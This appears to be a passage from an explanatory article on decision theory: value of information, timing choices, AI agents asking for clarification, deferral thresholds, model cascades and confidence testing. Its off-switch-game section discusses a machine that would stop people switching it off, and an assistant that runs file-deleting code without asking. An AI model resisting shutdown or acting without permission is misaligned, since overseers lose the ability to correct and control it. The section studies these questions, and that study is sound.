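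They tried these rules on ten network meta-analyses, which combine trials of many treatments even if no trial compared them all directly. The analyses came from British clinical guidelines, and each covered between 5 and 41 treatments. They compared the rules with one from GRADE, a widely used system for assessing medical evidence. The GRADE rule keeps treatments with a 97.5% chance of beating the reference by a minimal important difference. If any of the treatments it keeps beat another by the same standard, it narrows the list to the ones that do, and it can repeat this step.

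| Rule | Number of treatments recommended | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 to 14 | 5 |
| Loss-adjusted expected value | 2 to 11 | 3 |
| GRADE | 0 to 24 | 2.5 |

Adjusting for expected loss removed at most three treatments from a list and never changed which one came first. The GRADE rule left out the treatment with the highest expected value in three of the ten analyses. It can also favour poorly studied treatments. If two treatments have the same expected benefit, it may drop only the well-studied one, because the evidence on the other is too weak to show that the leader is better.

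The length of a list depends heavily on the minimal important difference. For the treatments to help people stop smoking, the committee's choice came to about 14 percentage points in the quitting rate. Six treatments, including the best, were within that distance of the best on expected value, and four were within it after the loss adjustment. The sixth treatment's expected quitting rate was 11 points below the best treatment's, which is a large loss for a smoker who has no reason to prefer the sixth. Wang, Davies and colleagues, in *Decision Rules for Multi-Treatment Recommendations Based on Net Monetary Benefit*, extended the rules to values that combine health gains with costs, and again found the results sensitive to the minimal important difference.

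Manski gives a different reason for using more than one treatment. He shows that a health planner who is unsure which of two treatments is better, and wants to minimize the largest possible regret, will always give some patients one treatment and some the other, because giving everyone the same one risks giving everyone the worse one. Splitting the patients also lets the planner compare the treatments. If A is 2 points ahead, these benefits come with an average loss of 2 points for each patient who gets B.

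## Deciding whether to gather information, ask or wait

When a decision can wait, the person making it can run a test, ask a question or hold off until they know more. This is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the effort and expense of learning more, plus any losses from the delay.

Information can improve a choice only by changing it. In the running example, A leads B by 2 points after correction, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 10 points. Knowing the true values would be worth 3.07 points on average, so the answer to any question about them is worth at most that much. Suppose the chooser can get one new measurement of the difference, whose error also has a standard deviation of 10 points.

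1. The existing estimate and the measurement are equally reliable, so the updated lead is their average. If the measurement puts B ahead by 12, the updated lead is 5 points in B's favour.
2. The chooser switches to B if the measurement puts B ahead by more than 2. The chance of that is 39%.
3. When the chooser does switch, B's updated lead averages just under 5 points. Otherwise the chooser takes A, as they would have done anyway, and gains nothing.
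4. Multiplying the chance of switching by the average gain gives 1.93 points.

Let e be the standard deviation of the measurement's error. The expected-loss formula gives the same answer if you replace s with s²/√(s² + e²), which is 7.07 here and measures how far the measurement is likely to move the estimate. This assumes that the errors are normal and that the measurement's error is unrelated to the error in the existing estimate.

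| Error in the measurement | Value of the measurement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.16 |

A measurement with an error of 10 is therefore worth losing 1 point for. A measurement is worth losing 2.5 points for only if its error is below about 6. Delay adds to the loss. If the first measurement takes six weeks and each week of waiting loses another 0.2 points, the total loss is 2.2 points and the chooser should take A now.

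Taking two such measurements together is worth 2.35 points, only 0.42 more than taking one. It's better to take one and look at the result before deciding on a second. If the first leaves A and B exactly level, a second is worth 1.63 points. If it leaves either option 10 points ahead, a second is worth about 0.01 points.

### Why close options are expensive to separate

Suppose a single observation of an option has a random error of 10, and the chooser observes both options equally often. The number of observations of each option needed to pick the better one 95% of the time is

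n = 2 × (1.645 × 10 / true gap)²

| True gap | Observations of each option |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 2 | 136 |
| 1 | 542 |

The larger samples also bring a smaller benefit. Tossing a coin loses half the gap on average, while choosing correctly 95% of the time loses a twentieth of it. With a gap of 2 points, the improvement over a coin toss is 0.9 points for 272 observations in total. With a gap of 1 point, it is 0.45 points for 1,084 observations, or about an eighth as much per observation. Such a study can still be worthwhile if the winner will be used on thousands of patients or customers.

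In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed deciding in advance which gaps between options are too small to matter. The chooser sets the smallest gap worth detecting and the required chance of finding the best option when its lead is at least that big. These two choices and the noise determine the sample size. Smaller gaps fall in the *indifference zone*, where the method doesn't guarantee the required chance of finding the best option. With two options, a wrong choice in this zone always loses less than the chosen threshold.

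If the threshold is 5 points, 22 observations of each option are enough. If the true gap is 2 points, the better option is still chosen about 75% of the time with that sample, and the average loss is half a point. More options need more data. With a threshold of 2 points, Bechhofer's method needs 136 observations of each option to find the better of two, and about 293 of each to find the best of ten.

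The threshold applies to the true gap, which can be much larger than the margin on the list. In the running example the margin is 2, but there is a 62% chance that the true gap is more than 5, in either direction. A modest study could therefore show which option is better. Searches become long and expensive when the options really are close, and the chooser usually discovers this only after starting.

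### When to stop deliberating

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) analyse someone who must pick one of two options without knowing how much they differ in value. Each second spent studying the options reduces the person's payoff by a fixed amount. The best policy is to stop once the estimated lead reaches a threshold that falls towards zero over time.

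The fall has two causes. As evidence accumulates, each new piece moves the estimate less. And if a long study has produced no clear leader, the options are probably about equally good, so the choice matters little. The running example shows both effects. Each measurement in the table has an error of 10, and after the first row the evidence leaves A and B exactly level.

| Measurements so far | Estimated lead | Average true gap | Value of one more |
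|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.1 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

If each measurement costs 1 point, someone who still sees no difference after three should stop and take either option.

The advice is different for a person who knows the size of the gap but not its direction. Suppose one of two boxes holds $100 more than the other. If the evidence so far favours neither, $100 is still at stake. The case for gathering more evidence is as strong as it was at the start, so the threshold stays constant.

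Starting beliefs also matter in ordinary choices. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same difference in value, because houses usually differ more. Their model also explains why slower choices are often less accurate in experiments. Easy comparisons produce strong evidence and end early, so the slower choices tend to be close ones, where the evidence is weak. Their proof of this pattern assumes that people have correct beliefs about the likely gaps in value.

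However, a decision can be slow without being close. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) warns that response time alone may be an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty. Someone may be slow because the information is hard to understand, in which case the delay is little evidence of how close the options are. If an hour of useful evidence has produced no leader, that suggests the gap is small.

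Telling everyone to hurry through close calls would help some people and hurt others. In the experiments reported in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), some people were slower than optimal and others were faster. The paper also discusses some earlier evidence that people spend too long on close calls. Participants in those experiments earned more when the researchers intervened to speed them up, and the researchers concluded that participants were wasting time on hard choices with little at stake. But taking longer on the hard choices wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the experiments mixed hard and easy choices without labelling them. Even someone following the best possible stopping rule would then spend longer on the hard ones.

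### Waiting when one choice is final

Waiting can also bring new information, which is especially valuable when one of the options can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher made this argument about whether to preserve or develop natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* simplifies it to one forest and two periods, and the following example adapts its figures.

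| Use of the land | Value in the first period | Value in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 20 | 300 or 40, equally likely |
| Farmland | 80 | 120 |

Clearing the forest now is worth 200, slightly more than the average of 190 from committing to keep it for both periods. But suppose the owner will learn the forest's second-period value before that period starts. An owner who waits gets 20 in the first period, then keeps the forest if keeping it is worth 300, or clears it for 120 if keeping it is worth only 40. Waiting is therefore worth 20 + (300 + 120)/2 = 230 on average, 30 more than clearing now.

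If the owner learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth only 190, and clearing now would be right. The information is therefore worth 40. Of that, 10 makes up for the advantage of clearing now, and the other 30 is the net gain from waiting, on which the owner's decision depends. Economists use the term "option value" for both the 40 and the 30. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts are equivalent, but the figures match only if waiting would be at least as good as clearing now even without learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate.

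The argument also depends on the information arriving whether or not the owner acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. If the owner can only find out how well the land grows crops by farming some of it, clearing a small plot might be better than waiting.

The case for acting now is stronger when the choice can be reversed. Suppose the owner could clear the forest now and pay to restore it for the second period. Clearing would bring in 80 immediately, followed by either 120 from farming or 300 minus the restoration cost. This beats waiting whenever restoration costs less than 120. In the running example, someone who can switch from A to B for free should start with A, provided they will learn just as much, because they gain 2 points on average for as long as they use A.

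Waiting can have irreversible effects of its own. In the OECD's example of climate policy, postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming and its damage to increase. If a deadline passes unnoticed, waiting also becomes a decision to do nothing. When doing nothing is unacceptable, the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for leaders of public agencies, recommends setting a default that takes effect unless the decision-maker replaces it in time.

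Estimates of how much waiting is worth vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people wanted a payment for giving up a year to learn more, and it came to over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup. Only 158 people took part, so that figure is uncertain.

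### AI agents that ask before acting

An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, often receives vague requests. It can act on the most likely interpretation or ask the user what they meant. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) derives the same rule for this choice: the agent should ask only if the answer is expected to reduce loss by more than asking adds.

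Many systems instead pick the question that removes the most uncertainty, which can waste the user's time. In the earlier oil-field example, learning how much oil is in the ground would greatly improve the forecasts for both plans but hardly affect which plan is better. Other systems ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%, and being asked is as bad for the user as losing 0.5 points. The question adds an average of 0.2 points if a correct answer is worth 1 point, and 2 points if a correct answer is worth 10. An agent using a 70% threshold would ask in both cases, although asking is worthwhile only in the second.

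*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models calculate the value of each question. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and works out the expected value of its best action. For each possible answer to a question, it updates these probabilities and recalculates that value. If the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking, the model asks the question. It repeats this process until no question is worth asking.

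Tests of the value-of-information method covered guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with details removed from the requests. In the guessing games, the model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points. The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide informally, or use a confidence threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, without any tuning. The table shows scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

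| Cost per question | Best-tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for each question was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method kept asking questions that weren't worth the penalty. Poor probability estimates may be part of the reason, since the calculation depends on the models' stated probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

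An agent can also act first and learn from the user's correction. Suppose it thinks the user is 52% likely to want A and 48% likely to want B. Asking loses 1 point, and so does a mistake that the user has to correct. Doing A immediately loses 0.48 points on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a mistake can't be undone and loses 10 points, acting immediately loses 4.8 points on average, so asking is much better.

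In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a method called REVOIR and tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the agent's first answer was final, methods based on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, letting the user correct answers reduced both the number of questions REVOIR asked and its total of questions and corrections, but both numbers rose for every other method. Giving reasoning models more time to think didn't solve the problem, since above a low setting they rarely asked for clarification.

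The other test, ADAPT, involved cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. REVOIR's model had been shown examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 49.5%. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users, who may be less patient or consistent than simulated ones.

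An agent also needs permission to act, even when a mistake could be corrected. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, treat staying silent, asking, suggesting and acting as alternatives in a single decision, but they require the agent to verify that it has permission. A user's past behaviour may suggest that they would approve, but it doesn't authorize the agent to act.

When several agents depend on one person, each question takes time that the other agents may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't need the answer. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can reply while it works. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one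 unit of work is added. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

The best order for answering questions also depends on who else is waiting. In another example, answering agent A first gives a total cost of 6.100, and answering agent B first gives 6.135. When agent C joins the queue, answering B first gives the lower total, 7.360 against 7.650. A's task is urgent, but A can probably find its answer in the records, while B probably can't and C certainly can't. If the person answers B while A searches, A will probably no longer need them, and they can answer C next.

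Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task and 29% lower than searching once before asking. Most of that saving came from weighing the costs of asking and searching, since a simpler policy that did this for each agent separately, ignoring the queue, was only 1.24% above the optimum. But with 48 tasks, allowing for the queue reduced costs by 12% compared with the simpler policy.

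They also ran purchasing tasks with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a scripted person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the new policy saved 11% compared with the simpler one, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the ten sets of tasks. When searching was equally expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it doesn't cover cases where an agent would do better to take the leading option and fix any mistake later.

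## Setting a threshold for handing the decision over

*Deferral* means handing the whole decision to someone else, whereas an agent that asks a question still makes the decision itself. *Abstention* means giving no answer in a hard case, whether or not anyone takes over. A system's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it acts rather than deferring or abstaining. Designers usually control coverage by setting a minimum confidence, so they need a way to choose that number.

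### Chow's rule

The standard method comes from Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which concerns systems that sort inputs into categories. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and deferral always costs c. If the system's confidence is p, acting costs 1 − p on average. Acting is therefore at least as good as deferring when 1 − p is no more than c, which gives the rule

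act if p ≥ 1 − c

If the loss from deferring is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. In the running example, the system's confidence in A is 97.7% when the error in the margin is 1 point, so it acts. When the error is 10 points, its confidence is 58%, so it defers.

The cost of deferral depends on what happens next. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a phone call to a customer representative. The cost can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a separate cost c for each one. If consulting a specialist costs 0.1 during the day and 0.4 at night, the threshold is 0.9 by day and 0.6 by night.

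With two options, confidence in the top option can't be lower than 0.5, so a system never benefits from deferring if c is 0.5 or more. With ten options, confidence can be as low as 0.1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) keeps c below 0.5, so the system always defers when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Many organisations know how many cases their specialists can review, but not how likely an error must be to justify a review. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, any limit on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to some value of c. Suppose radiologists can review 20% of scans, and the 20% with the lowest confidence are those below 0.92. The hospital is then acting as if c were 0.08, or as if preventing one error were worth about 12 reviews.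 A manager who thinks preventing an error is worth 50 reviews should find more radiologists.

### When some errors are worse than others

Sending a sick patient home is usually worse than treating a healthy one, so the two decisions need different thresholds. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the smallest expected loss and defer if that loss is greater than the loss from deferring.

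Suppose the loss is 10 for sending a sick patient home, 1 for treating a healthy patient and 0.3 for getting a specialist's opinion. If the probability of disease is q, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 10q, and treating has an expected loss of 1 − q. The system should send the patient home if q is at most 3%, treat if it is at least 70%, and refer everyone in between. It therefore refers a patient who is 95% likely to be healthy, but treats one who is only 75% likely to be sick.

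The same rule works for options valued in points. Handing the choice to someone who always picks the better option is worthwhile if doing so uses up fewer points than the expected loss from taking the first option.

### Why confidence and margin can disagree

With only two options, confidence determines the margin. A system that is 58% confident has a margin of 0.58 − 0.42, or 0.16. With three or more options, the margin can vary widely for the same confidence. Suppose a system assigns these probabilities to three diagnoses, X, Y and Z, for two patients.

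| Patient | X | Y | Z | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Tom | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Chow's rule treats Maria and Tom alike. If every wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, whether the missed diagnosis was Y or Z, then diagnosing X has an expected loss of 0.52 for both. With c = 0.3, the system defers both cases.

A rule that deferred whenever the margin was small could hand over decisions the system was more likely to get right while keeping ones it was less likely to get right. A system with probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 is more likely to be right than one with 0.40 for its first choice and 0.10 for each of six others, but the first system's margin is 0.02 and the second's is 0.30.

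The margin becomes useful when a cheap test can tell the top two options apart. Suppose a specialist costs 0.3 and always finds the right diagnosis. A lab test costs 0.1 and always distinguishes X from Y, but if the patient has Z, it returns X or Y at random.

| Response | Total expected loss for Maria | Total expected loss for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose X now | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lab test, then diagnose | 0.16 | 0.36 |
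| Specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Maria should have the lab test, because it resolves nearly all the doubt about her diagnosis. Tom should see the specialist, because the test would still leave a 26% chance that he has Z. Ha (1997), in a paper on document recognition, describes rules that make this kind of distinction by passing on a shortlist that excludes only the least likely options. If the shortlist included every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2, Maria's would contain X and Y, and Tom's would contain X, Y and Z.

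The margin also matters if confusing the top two options does little harm. Suppose X and Y respond to much the same treatment, so mistaking one for the other carries a loss of only 0.2. Diagnosing X immediately would then have an expected loss of 0.15 for Maria and 0.31 for Tom. If the only alternative is the specialist, with a loss of 0.3, the system should act in Maria's case and defer Tom's.

### Comparing the system with its helper

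A fixed cost of deferral makes sense if the helper is always right, or is equally likely to be wrong in every case. Most helpers are better at some cases than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when the system and the expert can both make mistakes: defer if the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the system's. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a fee c for each deferral:

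defer if (helper's chance of being right) − (system's chance of being right) > c

If the helper is always right, this reduces to Chow's rule. If the helper is right 90% of the time on every case, the threshold falls by 0.1, so with c = 0.3 the system should act when its confidence is at least 0.6. If the system has a 60% chance of being right on a case and the helper has a 55% chance, the system should act even if deferring carries no penalty.

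An expert may have information the system lacks, perhaps because privacy rules keep it out of the system's data. The system can still use past cases to learn where the expert tends to do better. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs only a record of the expert's decisions and the correct answers. It adds "defer" to the list of answers the system can give. During training, the system gets credit for the correct answer, and also for "defer" if the expert was right.

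With enough data, the score for each answer becomes proportional to its chance of being right. If the system's best answer has a 60% chance and the expert has a 90% chance, the scores are 0.6/1.9 (32%) and 0.9/1.9 (47%), so the system defers to the expert.

A simpler approach is to train the system on its own, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the system is simple. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the system can only separate categories with a straight line. If the system trains on all the cases, its line suits neither group, but if it learns to leave the larger group to the expert, it can find a good line for the smaller one.

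### Cascades of models

A *cascade* runs a model that needs little compute first and passes a case to one that needs more if the first isn't confident enough. The rule for deferring usually doesn't take into account how well the second model would do. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this is harmless if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every case.

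It fails when the second model is a specialist, for example when the first model recognises all sorts of photos and the second is trained mainly on dogs. The figures below are invented to show the problem.

| Photo | First model's chance of being right | Second model's chance | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Ship | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Photo with a random label | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

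A cascade based on confidence would defer the randomly labelled photo first, then the ship, then the dog. The best policy would defer only the dog. A wrong decision loses the difference between the gain and the fee. If the fee is 0.05, deferring the ship loses 0.35, while deferring the randomly labelled photo loses only the fee.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with a general image classifier and a larger model trained on 119 classes of dog. When the larger model was also trained on all the non-dog images, using its confidence hardly helped. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of them, using both models' confidence gave clearly better accuracy for the same number of deferrals.

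That comparison required running both models on every image, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. In practice, a small extra network can look at the first model's output and predict how much the second would improve on it. This network did better than confidence alone when the labels for some classes were random, because it learned not to defer images from those classes, where deferring wouldn't help. It also helped when some classes were rare in training but common in testing, since the larger model did better on the rare classes. But when the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the extra network fitted its training data well but did badly on new images.

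The larger model can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains its deferral rule to find cases where the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) instead targets the net value of calling the large model. Suppose the large model would correct a wrong answer on 20% of questions of a certain kind and spoil a right one on 15%. The net gain is 5 percentage points, so deferring isn't worthwhile if the fee is equivalent to 10, but a rule that counted only the corrections would still defer because it would put the gain at 20.

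Handing a decision over can improve results if the helper is better on the cases it receives, even if it isn't better overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) put its strongest model first in a cascade for finding false or unsupported statements in AI output. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when this model handed over the 20 to 30% of cases where it was least confident. For another type, handing over any cases made the results worse.

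A cascade has to run its first model on every case, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out, whereas a router that picks a model in advance can skip it. If the small model costs a fifth as much as the large one, a cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if it defers fewer than 80% of cases. If the cascade measures confidence by checking whether five answers from the small model agree, those answers alone cost as much as one call to the large model. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study by Bouchard in which these built-in costs limited cascades more than the quality of the deferral signal did.

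If the helper is a person, each deferral also adds to a queue. Deferring causes more delay when the queue is long, so the threshold should be lower then. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem with a language model that learns its own accuracy only from cases the expert reviews. Such a system should send the expert some cases it would otherwise handle itself, because if it stops deferring at some level of confidence, it gets no feedback on its mistakes there.

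### Whether confidence carries enough information

Two cases with the same confidence score can need different treatment. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* calls a score *sufficient* if the larger model's expected advantage is the same in all cases with that score (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026). If the score is sufficient, no other information about the case would improve the decision about whether to defer to the larger model.

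They tested this on six tasks using small and large versions of Google's Gemma 3. For each pair of models, they predicted which one would be right, first from the small model's confidence alone, then with added information, such as a numerical summary of the text. None of the improvements was statistically significant, so they used confidence alone.

But the test had almost no chance of finding an improvement. It compared the real result with ten random shuffles of the extra information, and by its own formula the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%. No improvement could have reached the 5% level, however large. (Most of the reported p-values are somehow below 9%, though none is below 5%.)

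Adding the text summary reduced the squared prediction error by 31 to 46% for sorting news articles by topic and spotting fake news, and by 16 to 26% for judging whether film reviews were positive. It increased the error by 5 to 12% on the other three tasks. Confidence alone therefore probably wasn't enough for the two news tasks, and a rule that also used the text could have led to better choices about when to defer.

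Charalampakos and colleagues allow a different threshold for each answer, which recovers some of the missing information. Suppose the small model labels one article "sport" and another "business", each with 70% confidence. At that confidence, it is wrong 15% of the time about sport and 40% of the time about business, while the large model is wrong 10% of the time about either. Deferring the business article prevents 0.3 errors on average, compared with 0.05 for the sport article, so the business threshold should be higher. The thresholds are best when one more deferral would prevent the same number of errors for every label that the system sometimes defers and sometimes keeps.

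With the smallest pair of Gemma models, this approach matched the large model's 90% accuracy on film reviews while saving 82% of the computation. On news topics it also matched the large model, but saved only 16%. In English-to-German translation, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, scoring 0.32 against 0.62 for similarity to the reference translations. The smaller model handled nearly all the translations under this policy, which saved 97% of the computation.

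### The off-switch game

Deferral is especially valuable when the helper knows what the system is trying to find out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The paper responds to the worry that a machine with almost any goal would stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

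The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off is worth zero. The person knows the action's true value, and a perfectly rational person allows the action only if that value is positive.

Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. If the robot acts without permission, it gets 2 on average. If it waits for permission, it gets the true value when that is positive and zero otherwise, which averages 5.07. Deferring gains 3.07 on average. This is also the expected loss of taking A in the running example, with inaction in place of B. When the judge is perfect, the robot never does better by disabling the switch.

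Real judges make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a judge who is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake, and show that

gain from deferring = s² × (judge's responsiveness) − |m| × (chance that the judge overrules the robot)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the robot's estimate. Responsiveness is how much the judge's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra point of value. The first term is the benefit of a judge who reacts to the true value. The second is what the robot would lose if the judge overruled it just as often but at random.

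The table applies this formula to a judge who estimates the action's value with a normally distributed error and allows the action if the estimate is positive. For comparison, the middle column repeats the value of a measurement with the same error, which is what the robot gains if it asks for the judge's estimate but makes the decision itself.

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Gain if the robot asks and then decides | Gain if the judge decides |
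|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.16 | −0.19 |

With an error of 20, the first term is 1.78 and the second is 0.93, so deferring gains 0.85. Once the judge's error is above about 40, the robot would do better to act alone. Handing over the decision can reduce the average result because this judge ignores the robot's estimate, whereas free advice can't if the robot weighs it correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

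The calculation depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose the judge makes mistakes at the same rate whatever is at stake. With a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worthwhile as long as the judge is wrong less than 38% of the time. If the robot wrongly estimates the standard deviation as 1, it won't defer to anyone who is wrong more than 0.4% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes the opposite problem, that a robot that is too unsure will keep waiting for permission and be of little use.

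The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

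| Operating system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is older or newer. Running it is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user allows it only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Under the best joint policy, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

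If the person or the AI could tell the other what they know, the two would run only compatible code and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. Otherwise, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can backfire by making the best joint policy defer less often.

These results assume that the person and the AI have the same goals and that asking has no downside. If their goals differ, the AI may have no reason to wait, and its own estimates are a poor basis for deciding when it can skip permission. A designer who is unsure about an AI's goals might therefore require it to always ask, and accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75 in the file example to keep control.

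## Testing whether confidence is a safe guide to deferral

A confidence threshold helps only if the system is right more often when its confidence is high. Some systems fail this requirement badly. A designer can check for this before anyone relies on the system by testing it on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to build it.

1. Run the system on every case and record its confidence and whether its answer was right.
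2. Pick a threshold and count the cases at or above it to get the coverage.
3. Work out the accuracy on those cases alone.
4. Raise the threshold a step, repeat, and plot accuracy against coverage.

The table gives results for two invented systems. Each handles 500 cases, 100 in each confidence band, and is right 75% of the time overall. The "next band" columns cover only the 100 cases just above the threshold.

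| Threshold | Coverage | Steady system, next band | Steady system, all cases acted on | Overconfident system, next band | Overconfident system, all cases acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 55% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 65% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 95% | 95% | 65% | 65% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the two systems look the same. But if a hospital raised the threshold to 0.9 to be safer, the overconfident system would still decide 100 cases and get 35 of them wrong. It would defer the other 400 to specialists, even though it would have got 78% of those right.

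### When accuracy rises steadily

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for a curve that never falls as the threshold rises. For any two thresholds, the cases between them must be right no more often, on average, than the cases above the higher one.

The proof takes a few lines. At threshold a, the system acts on the cases above b and also on those between a and b, so

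accuracy at a = w × (accuracy above b) + (1 − w) × (accuracy between a and b)

where w is the share of these cases that are above b. If the cases in between are right no more often than those above b, this average can't be higher than the accuracy above b, and moving the threshold from a to b does no harm. If they are right more often, the average is higher, and moving to b lowers the accuracy. The overconfident system breaks the condition between 0.8 and 0.9, where it is right 95% of the time, compared with 65% above 0.9.

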